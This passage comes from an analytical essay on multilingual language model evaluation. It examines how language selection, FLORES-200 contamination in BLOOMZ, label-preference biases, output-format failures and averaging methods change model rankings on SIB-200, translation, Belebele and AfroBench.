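XGLM's average for seen languages covers 30 languages, and BLOOM's covers 45 (one of its 46 is not in the datasets). Pokharel and colleagues mention this difference as a possible reason for XGLM's lead in topic classification. They also suggest that XGLM may have benefited from training on more text and a wider range of language families.

Results from the group's earlier study of topic classification suggest how much the choice of languages could affect a model's average score. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal grouped languages by resource level, a scale from 0 to 5 for how much data exists in a language. Without examples, the smallest BLOOM had an average F1 of 0.174 in 29 seen languages at levels 0 to 2 and 0.379 in 15 seen languages at levels 3 to 5, or 0.244 over all 44. XGLM's list has a larger share of well-documented languages, with only 13 of its 30 in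 the middle and lower categories. With 13 languages from its weaker group and 17 from its stronger one, BLOOM's average would have been 0.290 with no change in the model.

The choice of languages alone accounts for a gain of nearly 0.05. Whether this would have closed the gap with XGLM depends on the languages involved. The straightforward remedy would have been to compare the model families on the languages that both had seen.

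The choice of languages may also explain why Pokharel and colleagues' results differ from those of XGLM's makers. XGLM's makers tested at most 15 languages on any one task and found that larger versions of the model did better when given no examples. Pokharel and colleagues tested all 30 languages and found that larger versions were only slightly better at classifying topics.

"Unseen" is a loose category too. Asturian, which is closely related to Spanish, was not on the models' lists of training languages, yet its F1 of 0.52 was close to the 0.56 for Spanish. Croatian, also unseen, scored 0.32, although far more text exists in Croatian than in Asturian. Some unlisted languages were included in the training text by accident. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that BLOOM's training data contained about 20 million tokens of Thai, out of 341 billion in total.

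### Choosing by probability and writing freely

Pokharel and colleagues scored topics by the most probable label, so the models never wrote an answer. When a label consists of several tokens, its log likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities:

log P(label) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

Suppose a model splits "entertainment" into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.90. The label's probability is their product, 0.27, so the model chooses the one-token label "sports", which has a probability of 0.28, even though the first token of "entertainment" was the most likely next token. Details like this can affect which label the model chooses, but the answer is always one of the seven labels.

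Translation scores, unlike scores for choosing among fixed labels, also depend on whether the model stops in time and writes in the right language. If a model translates a sentence correctly but then adds an invented one, the extra words lower its BLEU score. If it continues in the source language instead of translating, its score is close to zero. *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023) reports that BLOOM often made both errors with no examples in the prompt, and made them much less often with a few. BLOOM's two-shot gain in translation may therefore come partly from the examples showing it when to stop and which language to use.

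Pokharel and colleagues similarly suggest that the gain on topics came from the examples steering the model towards one of the seven available labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scoring method already ruled out every other answer. The examples must have helped the model choose among the seven, perhaps by showing what each label covers or by reducing a bias towards some labels regardless of the sentence.

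Muennighoff and colleagues tracked a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ while they were tuning it. Its accuracy on language understanding tests kept rising, while its BLEU score on translation and summarisation jumped at first and then declined. Most of the tuning tasks had short answers, and the model had learned to keep its answers short.

They found that enforcing a minimum output length helped more than altering the training data. It raised BLEU by 9 points on one translation task without any change to the model. This setting alone could have changed the model's rank on that task, but it would not have affected a test scored by the probability of labels.

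### BLOOMZ had practised on FLORES-200

According to the abstract of Pokharel and colleagues' paper, only BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned model, clearly improved at translation as its size increased. But BLOOMZ's tuning data included FLORES-200, the source of the translation test. Having test material in the training data, called contamination, can raise a model's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

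Muennighoff and colleagues disclosed this in 2022. For a few African languages, such as Twi, FLORES-200 translations were the only tuning material they had. Pokharel and colleagues also knew about the overlap, so they plotted BLOOMZ's translation results on a separate graph and left them out of their table of slopes. They still presented BLOOMZ's improvement with size as encouraging for instruction tuning in general.

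*Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) had already excluded BLOOMZ's FLORES scores as unusable. To show why, the paper describes a test on 1,000 English sentences from news published between August and October 2023, which human experts had translated into Chinese. BLOOMZ did far worse on these than on FLORES, while the other models did about equally well on both.

The most detailed evidence comes from Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*. They had the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ translate FLORES sentences between 15 languages, then tried three directions again on two other collections. Its BLEU scores for translation out of English were:

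| Into | FLORES-200 | PMIndia | Mann-ki-Baat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 87.55 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Malayalam | 75.44 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Odia | 69.21 | 1.85 | 1.01 |

A score of 87.55 would be extraordinary for a human translator. BLOOMZ was evidently reproducing the reference translations it had seen in training, and could hardly translate into these languages.

Pokharel and colleagues tested only translation into English, which BLOOMZ could presumably do to some extent without having memorised the test sentences. But English was one of the eight target languages for which Tan and colleagues found suspiciously high scores, mostly between 40 and 90. BLOOMZ had memorised the target sentences and could reproduce them from source languages other than those it had been trained to translate them from. It scored above 10 into a few languages even from Ewe and Maori, which were not in its training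 data, and outperformed an uncontaminated Llama model of similar size.

BLOOMZ didn't need an accurate source sentence either. Tan and colleagues had Llama produce new source sentences by translating FLORES from Portuguese or Assamese. Some of these translations, such as those in Odia and Kikuyu, had almost nothing in common with the proper FLORES sentences, but BLOOMZ still scored between 20 and 60 when translating them into Tamil. Names often survived in the garbled versions, and the researchers suspected that these triggered BLOOMZ's memory of FLORES. Replacing all the names in good source sentences cut BLOOMZ's scores by 10 to 20 points. This evidence is weaker because a translation with new names can't match the old reference, and Llama's scores also fell by about 10 points for that reason.

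When a model has memorized the reference translations, a translation test partly measures whether it can recognize the source sentence. A name and a few words may be enough for that, which makes recognition closer to topic classification than to translation.

The scores in the companion study show some sign of this. By the same calculation as before, the standard deviation of translation scores without examples was about 4 BLEU points for BLOOM and 6 for XGLM, but 21 for BLOOMZ. BLOOM and BLOOMZ have the same architecture, sizes and pre-training. Instruction tuning could have improved BLOOMZ's ability to translate, but a spread five times as wide as BLOOM's looks much more like recall that works in some languages and fails in others.

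Contamination can also exaggerate the benefit of size. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately put test material into the training data of two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These are the average BLEU scores for translation into English from the six languages it lists, when the training data contained ten copies of the test sentences with their translations:

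| | 1 billion | 8 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.4 | 26.4 | 8.0 |
| Contaminated | 22.0 | 34.3 | 12.3 |

The larger model gained more from the leaked answers, so contamination increased the apparent benefit of size by about half. The same effect could partly explain why BLOOMZ improves with size in translation. Adding only the source sentences or only the translations made little difference in this experiment, which suggests that the models had to be trained on the two together to gain much.

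The leak favours BLOOMZ much less on SIB-200 topic classification than on translation. BLOOMZ's training data included the sentences, which may have made them easier for it to process, but nobody had published the topic labels when Muennighoff and colleagues tuned it. Ranking all three families by translation would therefore have put BLOOMZ too high, and the resulting difference from the topic ranking would have come from the training data rather than the tasks.

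BLEU may be especially easy to inflate in this way. Tan and colleagues trained Llama on FLORES translations to and from English until it had memorised many of them. On language pairs it had not been trained on, BLEU scores rose for most, by up to 16 points, but COMET scores fell for nearly all. Tan and colleagues suspect that perfect recall of some sentences raised BLEU while the other translations got worse.

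### What predicts a model's score

In *Beyond Data Quantity*, published a month before the scaling study, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues looked at the same results from another side. They wanted to know which properties of a model or a language best predict its score, and whether these are the same for both tasks. They considered twelve:

- for the model, its size, each language's share of the pre-training data and, for BLOOMZ, its share of the tuning data
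- for the language, its family, script, location, countries, number of speakers, vitality, digital support and resource level, and how many tokens it shares with other languages

They used these features to predict the scores with ten kinds of regression model, fitting each on 80% of the data and testing it on the rest. Models that combine many decision trees did best, while linear models did much worse, so the features probably affect the scores in combination.

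To measure how much each feature contributed, they used SHAP values, which are based on a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The method adds the features to a prediction one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result. Suppose the average F1 over all cases is 0.40. For one particular case, knowing only the model's size would change the prediction to 0.50, knowing only the language's share of training data would change it to 0.45, and knowing both would change it to 0.65:

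| Order | Added by size | Added by share |
|---|---|---|
| Size first | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Share first | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The two SHAP values add up to 0.25, the difference between the average and the final prediction. A feature whose SHAP values are often large, whether positive or negative, is important to the regression model. This does not prove that the feature causes high scores, since it may only be correlated with something that does.

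There were six set-ups for each task (three model families, each with and without examples). The most important feature was:

| Most important feature | Topic set-ups | Translation set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3 | 3 |
| Tokens shared with other languages | 2 | 1 |
| Share of pre-training data | 1 | 2 |

The results for the two tasks differ in only one of the six set-ups. Translation could plausibly depend more on the amount of training text, and topic classification more on shared vocabulary, since a few familiar words can reveal a topic, but a single set-up is very weak evidence for this.

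Model size has the highest SHAP value as often in translation as in classification, which is evidence against the idea that it hardly matters in translation. SHAP values compare features within a single task, so this result doesn't depend on comparing F1 with BLEU. However, two of the six translation set-ups use BLOOMZ, so contamination may have helped make size the top feature in up to two of the three set-ups where it ranks first.

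Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues don't discuss the contamination. They report that the share of tuning data had very little influence on BLOOMZ's scores, and conclude that pre-training matters more than fine-tuning. Their method couldn't have established that conclusion. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the mix of languages in the tuning data closely follows the mix in pre-training, so the two features carry nearly the same information and a regression model needs only one of them. Every BLOOMZ model had also received the tuning, so comparing BLOOMZ models only with each other can't show its overall effect. A comparison with BLOOM would have shown it, as the very large difference in the spread of their translation scores suggests.

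The paper also argues that its prediction errors are too small for any important feature to be missing, but this is more convincing for some set-ups than for others. R² was only 0.55 for BLOOM's zero-shot translations, which leaves almost half the variation unexplained. It was highest, at 0.95, for the two-shot translations of BLOOMZ, but that model is contaminated, so the features may be predicting how well it recalls the answers.

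### The earlier study, based on topics alone

In April 2024, before either of these papers, Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal used only SIB-200 to study what drives performance in multilingual models. They tested XGLM, BLOOM, BLOOMZ, GPT-3.5, mBERT and XLM-R. They only prompted GPT-3.5, and they trained mBERT and XLM-R on the topic labels. For each of 93 combinations of model, prompting or training method, and set of languages, they built a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the languages by a feature into groups with different scores. The first split uses the most informative feature.

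In seen languages, the most important feature was the share of pre-training data in 22 of 31 cases. In unseen languages, it was the script in 23 cases and the language family in the other eight. The paper concludes that models rely on similarities in script and language family to handle unseen languages, and that model size doesn't much change which features matter.

By December, script and language family had become minor factors, and model size and shared tokens had become the main ones. The choice of features is a more likely cause than the addition of translation, because the December results for topics alone show the same change. In April, each tree covered a model of one size, so size could not appear as a factor. The April analysis also had no measure of shared tokens, and script may have stood in for it, since languages with different scripts have few tokens in common.

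Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal warned in April that their findings might not apply to other tasks. That was sensible, given their paper's general title, because SIB-200 does not measure how well the same models write. They also could not have detected from BLOOMZ's topic scores that it had memorised translations of the test sentences.

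## Llama 3 trained further on 500 languages

Different teams built XGLM and BLOOM and trained them on different text, so many things could explain a difference between their scores. Researchers can make a closer comparison by training copies of one base model further on different text, which is called continued pre-training. In *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They named the four resulting models EMMA-500, after their earlier model based on Llama 2, because the training text covers more than 500 languages.

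In low-resource languages, one of the four does much worse than the original Llama 3 on topic classification but much better on translation out of English. After further training on text that included translations, the score on SIB-200, the classification benchmark, fell from 65.5% to 39.7%, while the translation score rose from 10.5 to 26.0 BLEU.

Ji and colleagues count a language as low-resource if their own collection contains fewer than a million tokens of it. This group includes widely spoken languages such as Standard Arabic and Swahili, apparently because the collection files most of its text in these two languages under other language codes. Llama 3 even scores slightly higher in this group than over all languages. The reversal also appears over all languages, where accuracy fell from 63.7% to 39.4% and BLEU rose from 9.9 to 24.0.

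### Two mixtures of training text

Each base model went through two kinds of further training, one with translated sentence pairs and one without:

| Type of text | Monolingual mix | Bilingual mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 38.9% | 26.3% |
| Translated sentence pairs | 0% | 32.3% |
| Computer code | 22.1% | 15.0% |
| Scientific papers | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Instructions with answers | 16.8% | 11.4% |
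| Books | 2.6% | 1.8% |

The monolingual mix also covers hundreds of languages and is called monolingual only because it leaves out the sentence pairs. To keep high-resource languages from dominating the data, Ji and colleagues used a tenth of their English web text and repeated the web text in low-resource languages 50 times.

They joined the sentence pairs into short documents, each with ten pairs in the same two languages. A line in such a document looks like this:

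`[eng_Latn]: The team won the match. [deu_Latn]: Die Mannschaft gewann das Spiel.`

The prompt in the translation test has nearly the same layout as the bilingual training data. It asks for a translation, then gives the source language in square brackets, the sentence, and the target language in square brackets. The models trained on the bilingual mix had therefore practised the test's layout as well as translation itself. Familiarity with the layout can't account for most of the gain, because the monolingual mix also more than doubled Llama 3's score, from 10.5 to 22.0 BLEU.

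The translation gains are harder to interpret for two other reasons. The bilingual models trained on 671 billion tokens and the monolingual ones on 419 billion, so they may have done better partly because they trained for longer. Some FLORES-200 translations may also have leaked into both mixes, because part of the instruction data came from xP3x, an extended version of the collection that had exposed BLOOMZ to FLORES-200. Such a leak would have favoured all four EMMA-500 models over the original Llama models.

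### Ranking eight related models

Ji and colleagues also tested two versions of LLaMAX, another team's attempt to extend Llama 3 to about 100 languages. The second version, LLaMAX Alpaca, had additional training on a set of instructions and answers. Together with the original models and the four EMMA-500 models, this makes eight models built on Llama 3 or 3.1. Their scores in low-resource languages, with their ranks in brackets, were:

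| Model | SIB-200 | Taxi-1500 | BLEU out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65.53 (1) | 23.61 (3) | 10.51 (7) |
| EMMA-500 Llama 3.1 Bilingual | 63.33 (2) | 25.42 (2) | 25.80 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.17 (3) | 22.02 (6) | 10.66 (6) |
| EMMA-500 Llama 3 Monolingual | 62.34 (4) | 22.16 (5) | 22.03 (3) |
| LLaMAX Alpaca | 60.91 (5) | 20.48 (7) | 12.44 (5) |
| LLaMAX | 49.70 (6) | 22.91 (4) | 0.49 (8) |
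| EMMA-500 Llama 3 Bilingual | 39.65 (7) | 26.72 (1) | 25.99 (1) |
| EMMA-500 Llama 3.1 Monolingual | 26.17 (8) | 19.62 (8) | 21.06 (4) |

Taxi-1500 is a second topic classification test, built from Bible verses. Eight models make 28 pairs, and Kendall's tau for each pair of tests is:

| Tests compared | Agreeing pairs | Disagreeing pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 and BLEU | 12 | 16 | −0.14 |
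| SIB-200 and Taxi-1500 | 17 | 11 | 0.21 |
| Taxi-1500 and BLEU | 17 | 11 | 0.21 |

The two topic tests agree on model rankings no better than Taxi-1500 and translation do. Rankings can therefore change between benchmarks for reasons other than the difference between classification and text generation.

BLEU and chrF++ ranked the eight models in the same order, and translation into English gave that order too.

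These tau values illustrate how rankings can differ, but they don't estimate how well the tests agree in general. For unrelated rankings of eight models, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.29 around zero, so none of the three values is clearly different from zero. Removing one or two models can also change the result a lot. Tau between SIB-200 and BLEU drops to −0.33 without LLaMAX and rises to 0.20 without the two EMMA-500 models that did worst on SIB-200.

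The same table in the paper has scores for 24 other models of similar size, including versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen. Over all 32 models, which make 496 pairs, tau is 0.42 between SIB-200 and BLEU, 0.18 between SIB-200 and Taxi-1500, and 0.09 between Taxi-1500 and BLEU. Topic classification on SIB-200 therefore agrees moderately well with translation, and better than it agrees with the other topic test. Many of the 32 models are also related to each other, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

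### Why the two topic tests disagree

*Taxi1500* (Ma, Imani and colleagues, 2023) uses the Bible because it exists in far more languages than any other usable text. The verses come from the New Testament, since many small languages have no translation of the Old Testament. Three annotators settled on six topics: recommendation, faith, description, sin, grace and violence. Crowdworkers then labelled 1,077 English verses, with ten votes per verse, and the majority label was applied to the verse's translations.

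These topics are harder to tell apart than sports and politics. The workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.44 out of 1. Ma and colleagues could have raised it by dropping the disputed verses, but that would have shrunk the dataset. They argue that low agreement on a subjective task doesn't necessarily mean the labels are bad.

The eight Llama models scored only 19.6% to 26.7% on Taxi-1500, where random guessing among six topics gets 16.7%. The test has 111 verses in each language, so the best and worst models were about eight verses apart. When every model is this close to guessing, small biases toward particular labels can decide the ranking. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 scored 8.2% on Taxi-1500, about half what guessing would get, but 48.9% on SIB-200. Ji and colleagues took the most probable label as the answer, so Qwen can't have lost points for invalid answers. It must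 have strongly favored labels that were usually wrong.

The Bible verses in Taxi-1500 may also favour some models. *MaLA-500* (2024) describes a version of Llama 2 trained further on more than 500 languages. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the model's first version came third of the 32 models on Taxi-1500 in low-resource languages, with 24.8%, but third from last in translation out of English, with 0.65 BLEU. The Bible is one of the few long texts available in many small languages, so training on hundreds of languages may include a lot of it. This could make a model familiar with Bible verses without making it much better at the languages.

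Micallef and Borg (2025), in *MELABenchv1*, found a similar weakness when they tested 55 models on Maltese. Most models struggled with Taxi-1500, which they attribute to the test's religious text. Adding a solved example to the prompt slightly lowered the average score on Taxi-1500 but clearly helped instruction-tuned models on SIB-200, which is also a topic test.

### What could have made SIB-200 scores collapse

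Two of the four EMMA-500 models lost much of their accuracy on SIB-200, and the other two stayed close to their base models:

| Base model | Before | After monolingual mix | After bilingual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65.5% | 62.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.2% | 26.2% | 63.3% |

Llama 3.1 came through the bilingual mix intact, so neither the translated sentence pairs nor greater fragility in Llama 3.1 can explain the damage by itself. The cause must be either the combination of base model and training text or chance variation in a single training run, since Ji and colleagues trained each combination only once.

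Continued pre-training can improve both translation and topic classification. The group's earlier EMMA-500 model, built on Llama 2, scored 32.0% on SIB-200, up from Llama 2's 22.7%, and 16.9 BLEU when translating out of English, up from 4.9. Llama 2 had more room to improve because it had seen about 2 trillion tokens before this training, compared with more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. The paper argues that such heavily trained models are harder to adapt, which fits the fact that the newer models got worse on more tests. That argument doesn't explain why only two of the four newer models collapsed on SIB-200.

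Further training clearly made Llama 3 forget some of what it had learned. On Belebele, the reading comprehension test, the bilingual version's English accuracy fell from 74.6% to 56.8%. But the monolingual version dropped to 56.0% on the same test and still kept nearly all its accuracy on SIB-200.

The model whose SIB-200 score fell to 39.7% improved on other tasks. Its BLEU score for translation into English rose from 25.5 to 36.7, and its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story rose from 63.4% to 68.4%. A model that can translate a sentence about football into good English can probably also tell that the sentence is about sports.

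The scores by language group are also evidence against a loss of language ability. The original Llama 3 scored 73.9% in high-resource languages and 65.5% in low-resource ones. After training on the bilingual mix, it scored between 37% and 40% in all five of the paper's resource groups. A model that had forgotten some languages should do much worse in those than in others. The drop to a similar level in every group suggests a cause that all the languages share, such as the English prompt or the English labels.

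The evidence that a model prefers certain labels is most suggestive for the monolingual version of Llama 3.1, which scored between 25% and 26% in every group. A model that always answered "science/technology", the first label listed in the prompt, would score about the same. The monolingual model may have given this answer to almost every sentence, although only a count of its answers could confirm this. Macro-F1 would also have exposed the problem.

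A model can develop such a preference for one label without getting worse at understanding the sentences. Suppose that after a sentence about football, a model gives "sports" a probability of 0.30 and "science/technology" 0.05. If further training makes "science/technology" ten times as probable after any sentence, its probability rises to 0.50, above the 0.30 for "sports". The model still gives "sports" a higher probability after this sentence than after one about elections, but the scoring depends only on which label is most probable.

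LLaMAX provides some evidence that a model can score poorly on classification because it fails to respond properly to the prompt. Its Llama 2 version scored 10.8% on SIB-200 in low-resource languages, below the 14% expected from guessing. After further training on instructions, it scored 28.7%. A modest set of instructions is unlikely to have taught the model to read dozens of languages, but it could have changed how the model responds to a prompt. The same training raised the Llama 3 version of LLaMAX from 0.5 to 12.4 BLEU when translating out of English, so failing to respond properly can greatly lower a translation score too.

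Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the sentence with a meaningless string, measuring how probable each label is, and then correcting the scores for any preference they found. If the accuracy of the two collapsed models returned to about 60%, the training would not have removed their ability to recognise topics.

**Sensitivity to the prompt.** Ji and colleagues gave the models three solved examples, so at least four of the seven topics had none. A model that relies heavily on the examples might choose their topics more often. The prompt also calls every sentence "news", although many come from a travel guide or children's books. The original Llama 3 performed well with the same prompt, so this explanation only works if the further training made the models more sensitive to the prompt.

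The test set-up seems to affect results on SIB-200. *MaLA-500* reports better results than existing open models of similar or slightly larger size on SIB-200 and Taxi-1500. But when Ji and colleagues tested the model's first version on SIB-200, it averaged 23.3% over all languages, barely above Llama 2, the model it was built on (22.4%), and below Llama 2's chat version (25.6%).

A preference for certain labels, possibly triggered by the prompt, fits the figures better than a loss of ability. But this is a guess until someone checks the individual answers. Ji and colleagues don't settle on a cause, and say that the data mix and training strategy need deeper analysis because the results are mixed.

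On SIB-200, the monolingual mix scores 23 points higher with Llama 3, but the bilingual mix scores 37 points higher with Llama 3.1. Until the cause of this reversal is known, the SIB-200 ranking is not enough to determine which training text is better. The translation results are more consistent, with the bilingual mix ahead by 4.0 and 4.7 BLEU.

### The opposite reversal in a smaller experiment

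Two months earlier, some of the same researchers had published a smaller study, *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama 3.1 and two other models on roughly 100 million tokens at a time, a tiny fraction of what EMMA-500 received. As in the later study, they compared training on text in single languages with training on translated sentence pairs, and tested the resulting models on SIB-200 and FLORES-200.

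This time, training on sentence pairs led to better topic classification but worse translation than training on single-language text. In low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 scored 56.9% on the topic classification benchmark SIB-200 before the training, 62.9% after training on sentence pairs and 52.0% after training on single-language text. But in translation from high-resource languages into English, the model trained on sentence pairs scored 7.5 BLEU, while the model trained on single-language text scored 25.5.

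The reason was easy to see in the output. When asked to translate an English sentence into Chinese, a model trained on sentence pairs wrote a Chinese translation, then the word "Marathi" and a colon, and continued in Marathi. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned to keep writing from the layout of the training data, in which the name of another language and more text follow each sentence.

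If a model adds unrelated text after a translation, making the output 3.4 times as long, all four of BLEU's precisions fall to about 1/3.4 of their original values, which is enough to lower a score of 25.5 to 7.5. The sentence-pair models may therefore have translated about as well as the others but failed to stop. Cutting off each output where the next language name appears would show how much of the difference remains.

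The lower BLEU scores are therefore a poor measure of what the models had learned, just as EMMA-500's SIB-200 scores may have been distorted by label preferences. It is less clear why EMMA-500 did not have the same problem in translation, since its sentence pairs had a similar layout. One difference is that each of its training documents used the same two languages for ten pairs. It also had far more training and a good deal of instruction data.

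Li and colleagues also found that adding computer code to the single-language training text raised accuracy on SIB-200, particularly in low-resource languages, but tended to make translations slightly worse.

### Winning more languages with a lower average

Even on a single test, the way researchers combine the languages can change which model looks better. Ji and colleagues reported the average score over all languages and also the percentage of languages in which a model ranked among the top three, five or ten. On Belebele, the two summaries favour different models:

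| Model | Average accuracy | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40.7% | 0.8% of languages | 25.4% of languages |
| EMMA-500 Llama 3 Monolingual | 39.7% | 9.0% | 37.7% |
| EMMA-500 Llama 3 Bilingual | 39.8% | 13.9% | 44.3% |

The original model has the highest average, but both EMMA-500 models reach the top ten in more languages. After training on the bilingual mix, accuracy fell by 17.8 points in English, 14.2 in Italian and 11.2 in French. It rose by 6.0 points in Northern Sotho, 4.2 in Khalkha Mongolian and 2.6 in Malagasy. In the average, the English loss alone almost cancels three-point gains in six other languages.

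Both summaries are correct. An average is useful if a point in English matters as much as a point in Northern Sotho. Counting languages suits someone who wants a model to be competitive in as many languages as possible, but it ignores the size of each gain. Some of the gains also start from scores close to chance. The original Llama 3 got 29.2% in Northern Sotho, where guessing would get 25%, and even the improved model, at 35.2%, gets most questions wrong.

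The top-ten figures don't quite prove Ji and colleagues' conclusion that their models do better than the original in more languages. Of Belebele's 122 language variants, the bilingual EMMA-500 model reached the top ten in 54 and the original Llama 3 in 31. EMMA-500 must therefore have beaten Llama 3 in at least 23 variants, because it was in the top ten there and Llama 3 was not. In the rest, either model could have been ahead. A direct count of the languages in which each model beat the other would show whether the conclusion is right.

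The choice of cut-off can also change which model ranks first. On Taxi-1500, LLaMAX reached the top ten in 58.7% of languages, compared with 44.8% for the monolingual version of EMMA-500 Llama 3. But the EMMA-500 model reached the top three in 14.6% of languages, compared with 6.1% for LLaMAX.

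## AfroBench: twelve models on 64 African languages

Most comparisons of language models average scores across several tasks, so the choice of tasks can change the ranking as much as the choice of languages. *How good are Large Language Models on African Languages?* (Ojo, Ogueji and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on five tasks in 30 African languages. By 2025, Ojo and a partly different team had expanded the study into AfroBench, which has 15 tasks, 22 datasets and 64 languages. They used it to compare ten open models with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

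In seven of the tasks, a model labels words or sentences, for instance by topic or sentiment. Five test question answering, knowledge or maths. The last three are translation, summarisation and restoring the accents and tone marks missing from a text. Translation runs in both directions, so each model has 16 scores.

The main text describes all the tasks as text generation, but according to an appendix, the researchers scored text classification and multiple-choice questions by the probability of the answers and had the models generate text freely only on the other tasks. They tried five prompts per task, or three for translation and summarisation, and reported each model's best result.

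Yoruba appears in 21 of AfroBench's 22 datasets, while 44 of the 64 languages appear in five or fewer. Kamba, spoken in Kenya, is tested only on topic classification and translation.

### Three open models and two directions of translation

Aya-101 is a 13-billion-parameter model that Cohere's research lab trained to follow instructions in 101 languages. On topic classification it beats two larger models, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Translation scores are in chrF:

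| Model | Topics | Translation into African languages | Translation out of African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101 | 70.3 | 23.4 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.4 | 27.9 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 25.1 | 37.9 |

Aya-101 leads by almost eight points in topic classification but comes last in translation into African languages. The ranking also changes with the direction of translation. Gemma is first in translation into African languages and last in translation into English or French. It is still last in that second direction when scores are averaged over the three prompts, with 32.7 against 35.8 for Llama and 36.9 for Aya-101.

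The topic scores combine SIB-200 with a collection of news articles, and the translation scores combine FLORES with three other collections, so different texts could have caused some of these changes. AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark covering 14 African languages, helps to rule this out because it takes its topic task from SIB-200 and its translation task from FLORES, which share their sentences. McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, the project's web page, recommends AfroBench-Lite for researchers with little computing power.

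On AfroBench-Lite, Aya-101 still leads Gemma in topic classification (76.0 to 66.6) and trails it in translation into African languages (31.8 to 39.1). Unlike on the full benchmark, it translates better than Llama, which scores 29.6. For these three models, Kendall's tau between the topic and translation rankings rises from −0.33 on the full benchmark to 0.33 on AfroBench-Lite. With only three models, swapping one pair changes tau by that much.

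Translation direction changes the ranking of stronger models less often. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* gives results for eight world regions, and in seven of them GPT-4o beats Gemini 2.0 Flash both into and out of English. In the eighth, East Asian languages, GPT-4o leads by 57.4 to 56.3 into English but trails by 32.8 to 33.7 out of English.

Some differences between translation directions look more like failed prompts than differences in ability. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 scored 59.0 for English into Swahili but 19.8 for Swahili into English, although English is the language it writes best. mT0-MT, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 48.3 and 57.1 in the same two directions. Across the test's 15 African languages, GPT-4 averaged 18.7 for translation out of African languages, about 20 points behind mT0-MT's 39.1. The paper also lists 18.7 as GPT-4's average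 for translation into African languages, but this seems to be a copying error, because the scores for the individual languages average 26.1, about the same as mT0-MT's 26.2.

### Aya-101's two zeros

Gemma averages 47.7 over all 16 scores, Llama 43.3 and Aya-101 40.1. Aya-101 ranks last on average, but it beats Gemma on seven of the scores, ties on one and loses on eight.

Aya-101 scores 0.0 in two of the eight columns, part-of-speech tagging (labeling each word as a noun, verb and so on) and named entity recognition. Without these two columns, Gemma's lead over Aya-101 shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.2 (47.0 against 45.8), and Aya-101 overtakes Llama, which has 44.6.

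Ojo and colleagues don't explain the zeros. Aya-101 scored zero with all five prompts on both tasks, so an unlucky choice of prompt is not the cause. Not knowing the languages is also an unlikely cause, because the tagging prompts list 17 labels and random guessing would get about 6% of the words right.

The most likely explanation is that Aya-101 didn't write its answers in the required form. The tagging prompts require a list of word-label pairs, and the named-entity prompts require labels and names separated by two dollar signs. In the 2023 study, mT0 also scored zero on named entities, and the researchers noticed that it didn't seem to follow the dollar-sign template. mT0 and Aya-101 are both instruction-tuned versions of Google's mT5. LLaMAX, which is based on Llama 3, also scored zero on named entities but 41.6 on tagging, so a model can fail at one format and manage the other.

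This remains a guess until somebody publishes Aya-101's answers. If they contain the right names in the wrong format, a more tolerant scoring program would recover much of the lost score. If the model just repeated the sentence, the zero would at least be a fair measure of what a user would get.

Aya-101 is weak at maths in English as well as in African languages, so the languages can't be the main reason for its low score. It scores 4.4 on the African-language problems, against Gemma's 27.0, and 11.6 on the English versions, against Gemma's 85.6. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) also reports results for African-language maths problems machine-translated into English. Translation raised Gemma's score from 28.5 to 46.1, but Aya-101's only from 4.6 to 7.9.

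### Averaging scores that measure different things

The AfroBench average combines accuracy, F1, chrF, exact matches in maths and BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meaning of words in a summary and a reference. These scores have very different ranges. AfroLlama, the model with the lowest average (19.3), still scores 50.8 on BERTScore, close to Aya-101's 52.4.

A task's effect on the overall ranking depends on how widely the models' scores vary. A high minimum score has no effect by itself, because adding the same number to every model's score leaves the order unchanged. Across the twelve models, the standard deviation is 25.7 points for intent detection (recognising what a user wants, such as booking a flight) and 8.9 points for translation into African languages. Intent detection therefore counts nearly three times as much as translation, although nobody chose that weighting.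 Scoring one standard deviation above average adds 1.6 points to a model's overall score for intent detection and 0.6 for translation.

One alternative is to rank the models on each task and average the ranks. Another is to standardise the scores, by subtracting the mean of the twelve models on each task and dividing by the standard deviation. Both are easy to calculate from the published scores:

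| Method | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 47.7 | 43.3 | 40.1 |
| Average score without the two zero columns | 47.0 | 44.6 | 45.8 |
| Average rank among these three (lower is better) | 1.72 | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| Average rank among all twelve (lower is better) | 3.41 | 4.53 | 5.38 |
| Average standardised score | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

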